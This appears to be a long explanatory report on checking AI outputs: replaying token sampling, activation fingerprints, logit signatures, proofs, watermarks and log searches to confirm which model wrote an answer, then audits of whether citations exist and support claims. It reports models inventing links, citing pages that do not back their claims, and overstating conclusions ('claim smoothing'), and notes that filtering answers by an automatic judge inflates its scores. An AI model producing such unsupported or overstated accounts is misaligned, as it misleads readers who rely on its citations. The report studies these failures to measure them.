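Take the position after "It is" in the bridge answer, with a temperature of 1 and invented numbers for three candidates:

| Token | Score | Noise from the seed | Sum |
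|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 398 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 420 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 1.3 |

The examiner's copy picks 412. If the record also has 412, δ is 0. If the record has 398, δ is 3.2 − 3.1 = 0.1, which rounding could explain. If the record has 420, δ is 1.9, which is much harder to explain by rounding. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, only about one honestly generated token in 10,000 had a difference that large, not counting tokens that the sampling filters excluded. With a cruder version of the same model, the rate was between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

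Those filters discard unlikely tokens before sampling. If the examiner's copy has discarded the recorded token, δ is infinite. The method therefore caps each difference before averaging over many tokens, so that a few extreme values cannot dominate the average.

The examiner also needs to know what average to expect from an honest provider. Karvonen and colleagues generated text with the correct settings on several types of GPU and computed the same average. The examiner sets the threshold so that few honest runs, for instance 1%, exceed it.

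Someone also has to fix the seed before the model generates the answer, for example by including it in a signed record. If the person presenting the answer could choose the seed afterwards, a perfect replay would show only that the model could have produced the text with some seed.

### How much text a replay needs

When the provider used the right settings, over 98% of tokens usually matched, although only 95% did for one honest combination of model and software. The researchers then changed one setting at a time. One change was 4-bit quantization, which saves memory and money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The table gives the AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used for semantic entropy) for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. Here, the AUC is the chance that a faulty batch of tokens has a higher average than an honest one.

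| Tokens | 4-bit weights | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.9999 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The bridge answer has roughly 40 tokens. The 4-bit model picked the same token as the full model 93% of the time, so it would produce about three mismatches in an answer of that length, while an honest run would produce about one. Chance can easily account for the difference. The AUC at 30 tokens falls from 0.87 to 0.61 if we consider only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest providers.

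Even the 300-token figure may not apply to a single answer of that length, because Karvonen and colleagues drew the tokens in each batch at random from many answers. Tokens from one answer share a subject and a style, so their errors may cluster, which could make the answer harder to judge. The experiments also altered the right model instead of substituting another one. A completely different model would probably be detected with fewer tokens.

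A mismatch does not always mean the provider did something wrong. In November 2025, the researchers sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, where no seed is necessary, to five companies serving Llama-3.1-8B. Groq's output was close to that of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but both put the user's question in an older template with an older hidden instruction, which probably explains much of the gap. An examiner who replays the bridge answer with the wrong hidden instructions would get a mismatch for the same reason.

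Only someone with the weights can do any of this. For a closed model, that means the provider or an auditor to whom it gives access. The provider must also have kept the old version of the model.

### Fingerprints of the internal computation

Tokens are a coarse signal because a match doesn't show how close the scores were. Activation-DiFR instead compares activations, the internal numbers from which a model computes its scores. A large model has thousands of them at each position. The provider multiplies them by a random matrix to compress them into a few numbers, such as eight or 32, and stores these as a fingerprint. The examiner does the same with a trusted copy of the model and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random compression roughly preserves distances, so a large distance means that the original activations differed too.

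On the same model as in the table, the fingerprint detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997. However, a match shows only that someone ran the right model over the text, not that the model generated it. If the provider's staff wrote "It is 900 metres long" themselves and ran the model over it, the fingerprint would match perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues call such a match a proof of "reconstructability", in contrast to authentic generation. In their tests, the fingerprints could not reliably reveal a wrong seed. At a false-alarm rate under 1%, the AUC stayed at about 0.51, even with 16 tokens. The researchers recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

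### Tests that judge an endpoint

Customers without access to a model's weights or seeds can test whether a service behaves like the model it advertises. In a model equality test, they collect many answers from the service and many from a trusted copy of the model, then check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Bruckner cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models failed such a test.

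Bruckner's own version needs only one-word answers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, models give certain numbers far more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. He gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages, usually 30 times each, and measured the distance between their answer distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At the threshold where both error rates are equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. Using about 120 queries instead of the full set raised the error rate to 10.6%. The study cost $34.44. The test could not distinguish one service, sold as a company's own flagship model, from an open-weight Qwen model.

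These tests apply to a service only during the testing period. If the chatbot passes in December, the bridge answer from September may still have come from another model. A provider might also route only some requests to another model. Song cites evidence that model equality tests fail when the substitute answers 20% of requests or fewer, so a service that passed could still have used another model for up to one answer in five, possibly including the bridge answer.

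### Signatures in the probabilities

A single step of generation can identify a model if the examiner sees the probabilities of all possible tokens, not just the chosen token (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*). Near the end of its computation, almost every current model rescales its internal vector to a fixed length, which places it on a high-dimensional sphere. The last layer then stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipse. The logarithms of the token probabilities, once centred, must lie on this ellipse, which is different for each model.

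In tests on four open-weight models, the model that had produced an output was always several orders of magnitude closer to it than the others were. The test could even distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from the last version saved before it.

Forging the signature of a closed model seems to require working out its ellipse from its outputs. If the model's internal list has *d* numbers, the ellipse has *d*(*d* + 3)/2 unknowns, and a forger needs at least that many outputs. For a modest *d* of 4,096, that is 8,394,752 outputs. The researchers estimate that collecting enough outputs from a 70-billion-parameter model would cost over $16 million, and that fitting the ellipse would take thousands of years with the methods they know. They can't rule out a faster method, and the protection falls well short of normal cryptographic standards.

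In one hypothetical dispute, a user sues over a harmful answer and the provider denies generating it. If the law had required the provider to share its model's ellipse with a trusted third party, that party could check who was right without seeing the rest of the model.

The user would need the probabilities, though, and a screenshot doesn't contain them. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to offer them, and only for a few models through workarounds. A valid signature on the probabilities after "It is" also wouldn't show whether the software then drew 412 or 398 for the bridge, because those probabilities are the same either way.

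### Proofs for customers who do not trust the provider

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince others that it ran a computation correctly without revealing secret inputs such as the model's weights. Early versions were slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of preparation and 19 days of proving.

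These systems also proved what a version of the model converted to whole numbers would output, and that version can choose a different token from the original model when two tokens are nearly tied. An honest provider might then be unable to prove its own answer.

FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, works on the computation the server actually performed. The provider first publishes a kind of hash that commits it to particular weights, number formats, hidden instructions and a sampling rule. The server answers normally while software records intermediate results. Afterwards, a separate program proves that a random selection of steps in the computation was correct to within rounding error. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights, the hidden instructions or the model's hidden reasoning.

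Checking only a random selection of the computation makes the method feasible. If at least half of the computation were wrong, each check would miss the problem with probability at most 1/2, and 105 checks would all miss it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The strict setting uses 105 checks in each of three categories. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, producing the proof took 3,878 seconds for a reply that took 3.84 seconds to generate. A newer version with 153 checks in total and a weaker guarantee took 570 seconds on a larger GPU, about 103 times as long as generating the reply. Verifying the proof took 11 seconds.

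This is a big advance on weeks of computation, but proving every answer would still take too much computing. Song suggests proving about 1% of them. He also ran the system on a model with 4 billion parameters, but with only six checks.

By default, a proof can pass even if just under half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the tokens requires 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much computation. One wrong number in a 40-token answer is 2.5% of the tokens, which is below both limits, so the proof could still pass. Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system does not protect against.

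Trusted hardware adds much less overhead. Some GPUs can run a model in a sealed mode and sign a statement about which software they ran. Song cites measurements on one such chip, where sealed mode reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. The customer then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider.

### Watermarks

A text watermark slightly changes the model's word probabilities. In a simple design, before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select half of the vocabulary and slightly raise its scores. Someone with the key can later count how many tokens fall in the selected halves. In ordinary text, about 50% of tokens should.

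Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts, as an invented example shows. Suppose the watermark raises the share of tokens from the selected halves to 70%, and the examiner wants to flag no more than about three unmarked texts in 100,000. A 200-token text then needs at least 129 tokens from the selected halves to be flagged, and about 96% of watermarked texts of that length would reach that number. A 40-token text, like the bridge answer, needs at least 33, and only about 6% would reach it. According to a report that Uuk summarises, the drafters of the EU's code of practice on marking settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. One of the drafting chairs told the reporter that watermarking harms quality only in texts shorter than that.

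In August 2026, Anthropic had not disclosed how Claude's watermark worked and was still developing detection tools for the public, according to CyberInsider's *Anthropic adds invisible watermarks to Claude-generated text*. Outsiders therefore couldn't calculate the watermark's real error rates.

A detected mark would show that Claude probably had some part in the text, but not that it supplied the facts. Axios reports that the mark can appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated. A model trained on watermarked text can also pick up traces of the mark, which makes it harder to attribute the text to one system. Failing to find a mark in a text as short as the bridge answer is little evidence either way.

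### Searching the provider's own store

A provider that keeps its past conversations can search them for the text in the screenshot. If it finds the bridge answer in the user's account at the right time, that is strong evidence that the system gave the user that answer. None of the statistical methods can provide such evidence.

Exact matching works for answers of any length, but a short or common answer may appear in many users' accounts. The highest rate of identical responses in *Ask Again* was 0.062% of pairs. At that rate, if 10,000 other users had asked the same question, an answer would have about six exact duplicates on average. Duplicates are much more common at temperature zero without retrieval, as in the Feynman experiment. Without an account and a time, a match shows only that the model gave this answer to somebody.

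Failing to find the text is weaker evidence, because the provider may have deleted the conversation, or the screenshot may omit part of the answer, in which case the hash of the visible text won't match the hash of the full text. Finlayson and colleagues mention a database of every output as a safeguard for their signatures, but warn that it might be too expensive to maintain at scale.

The provider also runs the search itself, on data the user cannot see. If the provider reports that it never gave the answer, the user cannot check this unless they kept a signed hash or an auditor can inspect the store.

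## Whether a cited source exists and supports the claim

Suppose the provider finds the bridge answer in its store and confirms that its model wrote it. The reader still needs to know whether the citations back it up. Checking them takes five steps. For the second sentence, "It is 412 metres long [1][2]", the steps go like this:

1. Split the answer into claims. This sentence contains one, about the length.
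2. Restore any context the claim needs. "It" becomes "the Tarn Hollow Bridge".
3. Open each link to see whether it leads to a page. Both do.
4. Find the passage on each page that deals with the claim. The county archive page has none, and the 2026 article gives a length of 412 metres.
5. Judge whether the passages support the claim fully, partly or not at all. The article supports it fully.

A person can check the citations in one short answer in a few minutes. Audits cover thousands of answers, so auditors leave most of the checking to software, which can make mistakes at every step.

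### Splitting an answer into claims

In their audit of Google's AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the text into claims. It broke compound sentences into single facts, replaced pronouns with names, and dropped headings and repetition. Two annotators checked its work on 100 Overviews. Of the 1,379 claims it produced, only 24 were faulty, half of them because they still depended on something outside the claim. But the model also left out 273 facts, about one in six, and facts omitted at this stage never have their citations checked.

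The result also depends on how much text counts as one statement. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) treated each sentence as one statement. In their audit of health questions, Agnoli and colleagues treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and passed it if at least half of its factual sentences had support. Under that rule, a two-sentence bullet point would pass if one sentence gave a well-sourced opening date and the other gave an invented length.

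Restoring context requires a rule for when a claim is complete. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines a "standalone proposition" as a sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only when it was said. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because it leaves out when. Adding "when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out" completes it.

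The same researchers define when a claim is attributable to identified sources (AIS). A standalone claim *s*, made at time *t*, is attributable to *P*, the set of texts the system supplied with it, if a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

In the bridge example, the hearer would have to agree that, according to the 2026 article, the Tarn Hollow Bridge is 412 metres long, even if they had measured it themselves and got 350 metres. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source and the truth of the claim to other checks.

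### Whether the link leads anywhere

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave the tools excerpts, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within the first three results. The tools often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. They also invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites. The test measured whether a tool could identify a source from its text, not whether it could find support for a claim, and newer products have since replaced the tools it covered.

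In a larger study from April 2026, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch counted a link as dead if the server returned an error or didn't respond. They then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. A saved copy shows that the page once existed. If there was no copy, they classed the link as hallucinated, meaning that the page had probably never existed.

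The study began with answers from ten models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to 100 research questions. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links in the answers were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% had probably never existed. The counts for the ten models add up to 23,269 links, but the paper's summary gives 53,090, which may include models that the researchers excluded from the analysis.

They also collected 168,021 links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered experts' questions in 32 fields. About 8.2% of the links were dead, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

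Rao and colleagues report that research agents, which search and read over many steps before writing a cited report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with a simpler search function. The agents' higher rate comes largely from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, which is below the average for models with simpler search.

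The rates of invented links are better read as estimates than as lower bounds. The researchers call them lower bounds partly because they did not count a page as dead if it blocked their software. But the archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never saved would count as invented, which would make the rate too high.

Most dead links are easy to remove. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program, urlhealth, that tests a link and looks for a saved copy. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions.

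| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool | Links the tool couldn't classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The 0.6% figure for GPT-5.1 may be too low. A separate breakdown of the links it proposed lists 1.8% as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with 0.6% unless the model dropped some of them before its final answer. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work.

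The researchers opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser. Only 11% were dead, but 57% led to a paywall or another barrier. An auditor can tell that such a page exists but can't read it to check the claim. The study measured only whether pages loaded, and a model that replaces a dead link with a live one may choose a page unrelated to the claim.

### Scoring the support

Gao and colleagues built a benchmark called ALCE that turns the judgement of support into two scores. It uses a judge, φ(premise, hypothesis), which returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. A statement *s* with a set of citations *C* has a citation recall of 1 if *C* contains at least one citation and

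φ(all the texts in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1

Otherwise its recall is 0. Citation precision applies to each citation separately. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations support it without *c*:

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(the other texts in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. An answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations. The bridge answer has three statements and four citations:

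| Statement | Citation | Supports it alone? | Do the others suffice? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1932 | [1] | Yes | There are no others | 1 |
| 412 metres long | [1] | No | Yes | 0 |
| 412 metres long | [2] | Yes | No | 1 |
| First steel arch bridge in its county | [2] | Yes | There are no others | 1 |

Each of the three statements has citations that together support it, so recall is 3/3. One of the four citations adds no support, so precision is 3/4. High recall doesn't guarantee truth, though Gao and colleagues prioritize it because, in their view, it entails "a well-supported and truthful answer". Two of the bridge answer's three claims rest only on Source 2, which someone made from the model's own earlier text, yet the answer has perfect recall. Its precision is below 1 only because it also cites the archive page, the better of its two sources.

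A system can also get high citation scores without being useful. Gao and colleagues found that a system can score almost perfectly by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE measures fluency and correctness separately.

ALCE's results are more dated than its definitions. The researchers tested 2023 models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on passages of 100 words. On questions from a Reddit forum, even the best models failed to provide complete support about half the time. The judge, a small model by current standards, agreed with human raters on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements.

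### Two audits of Google's citations

The 2026 audits of AI Overviews used newer judges and whole web pages. Xu and colleagues, who found that nearly one claim in nine lacked support, took their queries from Google's lists of trending searches over 40 days in March and April. More than half were about sports. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, compared every claim with the cited pages and chose one of five verdicts:

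| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page supports the claim explicitly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page supports it | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |

The last three verdicts make up the 11% that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. For example, one Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although according to a cited page the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another named a Coachella ticket seller that did not appear in any of the cited pages.

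To test the judge, two annotators reviewed 20 examples of each verdict. They agreed with all 60 verdicts of missing, contradicted or conflicting support, so the failures the judge found are probably real. The number it missed is harder to estimate because the 20 "clear" verdicts represent 82,933 claims. One of those 20 overstated the support, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. If many of the claims wrongly judged "clear" have no support, the 11% figure is too low, but it could also be too high because the crawler failed to read social media pages.

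Agnoli and colleagues took their health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic medical conversations, and collected the Overviews over three days in September 2026. The Overviews contained 24,060 statements, but the researchers could score only 12,175 of them. Most of the rest were headings, conversational text, or facts without a citation. Others cited a page the software couldn't read.

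HallOumi, an open classifier built to compare AI-written text with source documents, found support for 47.1% of the scored statements. People who checked 100 of them were more lenient. HallOumi passed 51 of the 67 statements that they considered supported, a sensitivity of 76.1%. It rejected 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported, a specificity of 90.9%. A standard formula from medical screening uses these two rates to correct the result:

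(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

This is where the study's estimate of 56.7% comes from. Its confidence interval is wide because the correction depends on only 100 statements. Only one person read each statement, so the study can't show how often two people would agree.

The estimate also leaves out 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. ALCE would give each a recall of 0. Counting them as failures lowers the share of supported statements to about 40%.

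The two audits also checked citations differently, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page that the Overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages attached to the statement. Suppose the bridge answer had cited only the archive page for the length, and the 2026 article only for the "first" claim. Xu's method would have passed the length because the article gives it, but Agnoli's would have failed it. Agnoli's stricter method is closer to what a reader sees after clicking a citation marker.

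The choice of judge probably matters too. Agnoli and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, featured in the *New York Times*, in which HallOumi classified 67% of statements in AI Overviews as supported. That is well below Xu's 89%.

### Answers built for mechanical checking

Finding the right passage on a long page is slow for a person and error-prone for software. It's easier if the model copies the exact words that support each claim, because a program can then search the source for those words without judging their meaning. In the bridge answer, this would expose the problem with the citation to the archive page, which doesn't contain a length for the model to copy.

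Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested such a system in September 2026 (*Verifiable by Construction*, 2026). They gave 14 models the relevant sections of four clinical guidelines and asked 222 questions that software had generated from the guidelines. Each claim needed a quotation from a named section. The program accepted exact matches, ignoring differences in capitalization, spacing and similar formatting. It also accepted quotations with an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appeared in the section in the right order.

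The rule for ellipses could let a serious distortion through. If a source contains "The bridge was not the first steel arch bridge in the county", the quotation "The bridge was … the first steel arch bridge in the county" would pass. Few models in the study used ellipses often, and the strongest hardly used them, but an auditor would do well to read any quotation that contains one.

After the program had confirmed that the quotations were genuine, another model judged whether they supported every detail of the claim, using only the question, the claim and the quotations. A further search looked for the missing evidence in the rest of the text that the model had read. These are the results for five of the models, as shares of all their claims:

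| Model | Had a genuine quotation | Quotations gave full support | Full support after the further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always quoted accurately, but its quotations were often too short to support the whole claim. In one answer, it recommended counselling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The supporting quotation included the drug, dose and purpose, but not the 12 weeks. A clinician who saw the genuine quotation could easily assume it covered the timing too.

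Most of the missing details were in the guidelines, so Opus 5's low score mainly reflects incomplete quotation rather than invention. Its long sentences made the problem worse. Its quotations fully supported 59.3% of its quoted claims under 25 words, but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 81.0% and 72.1%, so length explains only part of the difference between the two models. When Zhang and colleagues asked for quotations covering every point, most models improved, though a gap remained.

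Sometimes the quotation covered the right subject but the claim went further. A model might turn "should" into "must", or apply advice for people with diabetes to all patients. These errors were much less common than missing details, but a string search can't detect them either.

SymGen, a 2023 method that Zhang and colleagues cite as an example of precise attribution, applies a similar idea to tables. The model writes a reference to a table cell wherever a value belongs, and software fills in the value. For the bridge, the model might write "It is {length} metres long", and the software would replace the reference with 412. The number then always matches the cell, and the reader can trace it back with a click. But the model still chooses the cell and writes the words around it, so it could pick the wrong cell and give the bridge's width as its length.

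### Where automatic judges go wrong

After a quotation check, a person or a model must still decide whether the quoted words support the claim. Four kinds of claim are especially hard to judge, as these invented examples show.

| Difficulty | Claim | Cited text | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial support | The bridge opened in 1932 and is 412 metres long | "The bridge opened in 1932" | Partly supported |
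| Several sources | The bridge is longer than the Mill Lane Bridge | One page gives 412 metres for the first bridge, and another gives 390 for the second | Supported by the two pages together |
| Dates | The bridge is over 90 years old | "The bridge opened in 1932" | Supported in 2026, but not in 2009 |
| Negation | It was the first steel arch bridge in its county | "It was not the first steel arch bridge in the county" | Contradicted |

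The result can depend entirely on how partial support is counted. In the clinical study, 645 claims by Claude Opus 5 had at least one genuine quotation. The quotations fully supported 37.8% of these claims and at least partly supported 99.7%. Both figures are correct, but it would be very misleading for a company to advertise the second without explaining it.

Judges also disagree about when a source fully supports a claim. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Their main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a kappa of 0.858 with one human annotator and 0.810 with another on 70 cases. Its kappa with another model, Grok 4.3, was only 0.647 on the full set of claims.

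ALCE has a different problem with partial support, because its judge can answer only yes or no. If the archive page gave only the opening date and the 2026 article gave both the date and the length, a sentence stating both facts might cite both pages. ALCE would then call the archive page irrelevant, because it doesn't support the whole sentence and the article is enough without it. Human raters following ALCE's instructions would give the archive page credit for the date. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this flaw makes their automatic precision score lower than the human one.

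How the software presents the evidence affects whether it can verify a claim that needs several sources. ALCE joins all the cited texts before judging, so it can handle the comparison with the Mill Lane Bridge. HallOumi read long pages in overlapping pieces of 1,600 tokens, and Agnoli and colleagues passed a sentence only if a single piece supported it. No piece would contain both lengths, so the comparison would probably fail the check.

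Reading one piece at a time can also make a judge too lenient. If a claim gave 412 metres, and one cited page agreed but another gave 398, the claim would pass under Agnoli's rule because of the first page. Under Xu's rule, it would be marked as ambiguous and counted as unsupported.

A judge who can see all the evidence may still need outside knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, based on a text that lists films of 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is correct, but the judge must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times refer to the cinema versions. Two careful judges could therefore disagree about whether the text alone supports the claim.

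In the AI Overviews audit, one Overview stated that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. The only cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony, and another cited page gave a typical length for the show. The judge labeled the claim "vague", which Xu and colleagues count as supported. But the sources supported only a guess about 2026, which the Overview presented as part of the schedule. Counting all "vague" claims as unsupported would raise the audit's failure rate from 11.0% to 15.4%.

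There is less evidence on negation because the accuracy figures from these audits cover all claims or each type of verdict, with no separate figure for negated claims. Before trusting a judge, an auditor can take passages that support a claim, insert "not" in the right place, and check whether the verdict changes to "contradicted". Swapping 1932 for 1923 tests dates in the same way. A judge that misses many of these edits is probably responding to shared vocabulary more than to meaning.

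Judges also become less reliable when a system uses them to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On a set of questions about Wikipedia topics, the automatic score rose by 8.6 percentage points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the score from human raters rose by only 4.6. On the questions from Reddit, the automatic score rose by 10.2 points and the human score by 8.9, so human raters confirmed most of that gain. An auditor should therefore find out which judge a provider used to train its model or filter its answers, and use a different one.

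## Following a claim through a research agent's report

Comparing a research agent's report with its cited pages can show that a citation fails, but not which of the agent's steps went wrong. The agent may have invented an unsupported sentence, or it may have found the fact in a good source and dropped the citation in a later step.

### From a web page to the final sentence

Many of these systems split the work among several model-driven programs, each also called an agent. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual roles. A search engine returns pages, and a searcher shortens them to snippets (verbatim extracts) or summaries. Researcher agents turn these into notes with citations. An orchestrator merges the notes into the final report, often without seeing the pages.

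Suppose such a system writes about the Tarn Hollow Bridge from a single invented page:

| Step | Length | Opening date |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | "The first plans gave a length of 412 metres" | "The bridge opened in June 1932" |
| Researcher's note | The bridge is 412 metres long | The bridge opened in the 1930s |
| Final report | It is 412 metres long [3] | It opened in 1932 [3] |

The length in the report matches the note, but the note records a plan as a fact. The date goes beyond the note, but the page supports it, perhaps because the orchestrator's model had the year in its parametric memory. Checking the report against the page would flag only the length, and checking it against the notes would flag only the date.

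Hirsch and colleagues found both patterns in AI-Q, an open-source research agent from Nvidia. In one run, the search tool's summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would feed tracking data into joint databases, which none of the retrieved pages mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim with two links, and the orchestrator reworded it and cited three. Both accurately passed on what they were given, but the claim was invented and the links led to real articles that didn't support it. In another run, parts of a sentence about Japanese consumers and food safety were missing from the notes, although the cited page discussed some of those parts.

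### Finding the step that went wrong

To locate errors, Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with the input that agent received. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, looks for input passages that support a sentence and checks their citations. It can report four errors:

- **Hallucination:** the input does not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the sentence depends on input text that had no citation.
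- **Uncited output:** the input had citations, but the sentence has none.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has citations but lacks some that it needs.

The search starts with a sentence in the final report that fails an ordinary citation check. If the orchestrator handled that sentence correctly, the search moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and continues until it finds an error or reaches a raw page.

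Graduate students did the same task by hand for 50 sentences from AI-Q. They saw each sentence with the agent's inputs and chose one of the four errors, "no issues" or "doesn't need citations". Two people labelled each sentence (kappa = 0.71), and a third settled disagreements. The automatic method's labels matched theirs for 76% of the sentences, and its supporting passages matched for 75% of the relevant ones.

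Following a claim back through two agents requires two correct judgements. If each is right 76% of the time, independently, both are right only 58% of the time. This estimate is a little low, because a judgement that confuses two kinds of citation error still identifies the agent at fault.

The researchers ran the method on 20 questions with the three top-ranked open-source systems on a public leaderboard. Each agent's error rates come from a sample of its sentences.

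| System | Citation recall of the report | Researcher's error rate | Orchestrator's error rate | Report errors traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 70.8% | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 46.6% | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's researcher made mistakes far more often than its orchestrator, but the method attributed only 14.8% of AI-Q's errors to the researcher. One reason is that many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. Another is that the method works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. A perfect orchestrator would therefore probably remove fewer errors than the 84.7% attributed to the orchestrator.

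About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors involved citations rather than invented content. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the report errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit uses one small model for every role. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model's strength matters more than the system's structure, but they did not test this by swapping models.

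Agents that shortened one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's snippets had an error rate of 3.8%, compared with 62.0% for its summaries of several pages. The researchers therefore gave the orchestrator snippets instead of notes, which raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked about as well. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so part of either gain may be due to chance.

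### Conclusions stronger than their evidence

A conclusion can have real support in its sources and still overstate what they show together. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a claim smoothed if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
2. Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
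3. The conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

In their main example, a report compared two ways of generating images and concluded that building them from tokens looked more promising than diffusion, which starts from noise and gradually removes it. The report cited a paper on the token-based model Emu3, which had beaten the diffusion model SDXL in a human evaluation. But a table in the same paper showed that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on another test, GenEval. Someone who checked the citation only by looking for a supporting passage would find one and could miss the lower score.

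Their measure, SmoothScore, first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one agent searches all the cited documents for support, and another searches them for limits and counterevidence. The software groups the findings by topic, such as cost. A judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means material smoothing, and 4 or more means severe smoothing.

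These are the results on ResearcherBench, the largest of four question sets:

| System | Mean score | Material smoothing | Severe smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1.93 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 1.95 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
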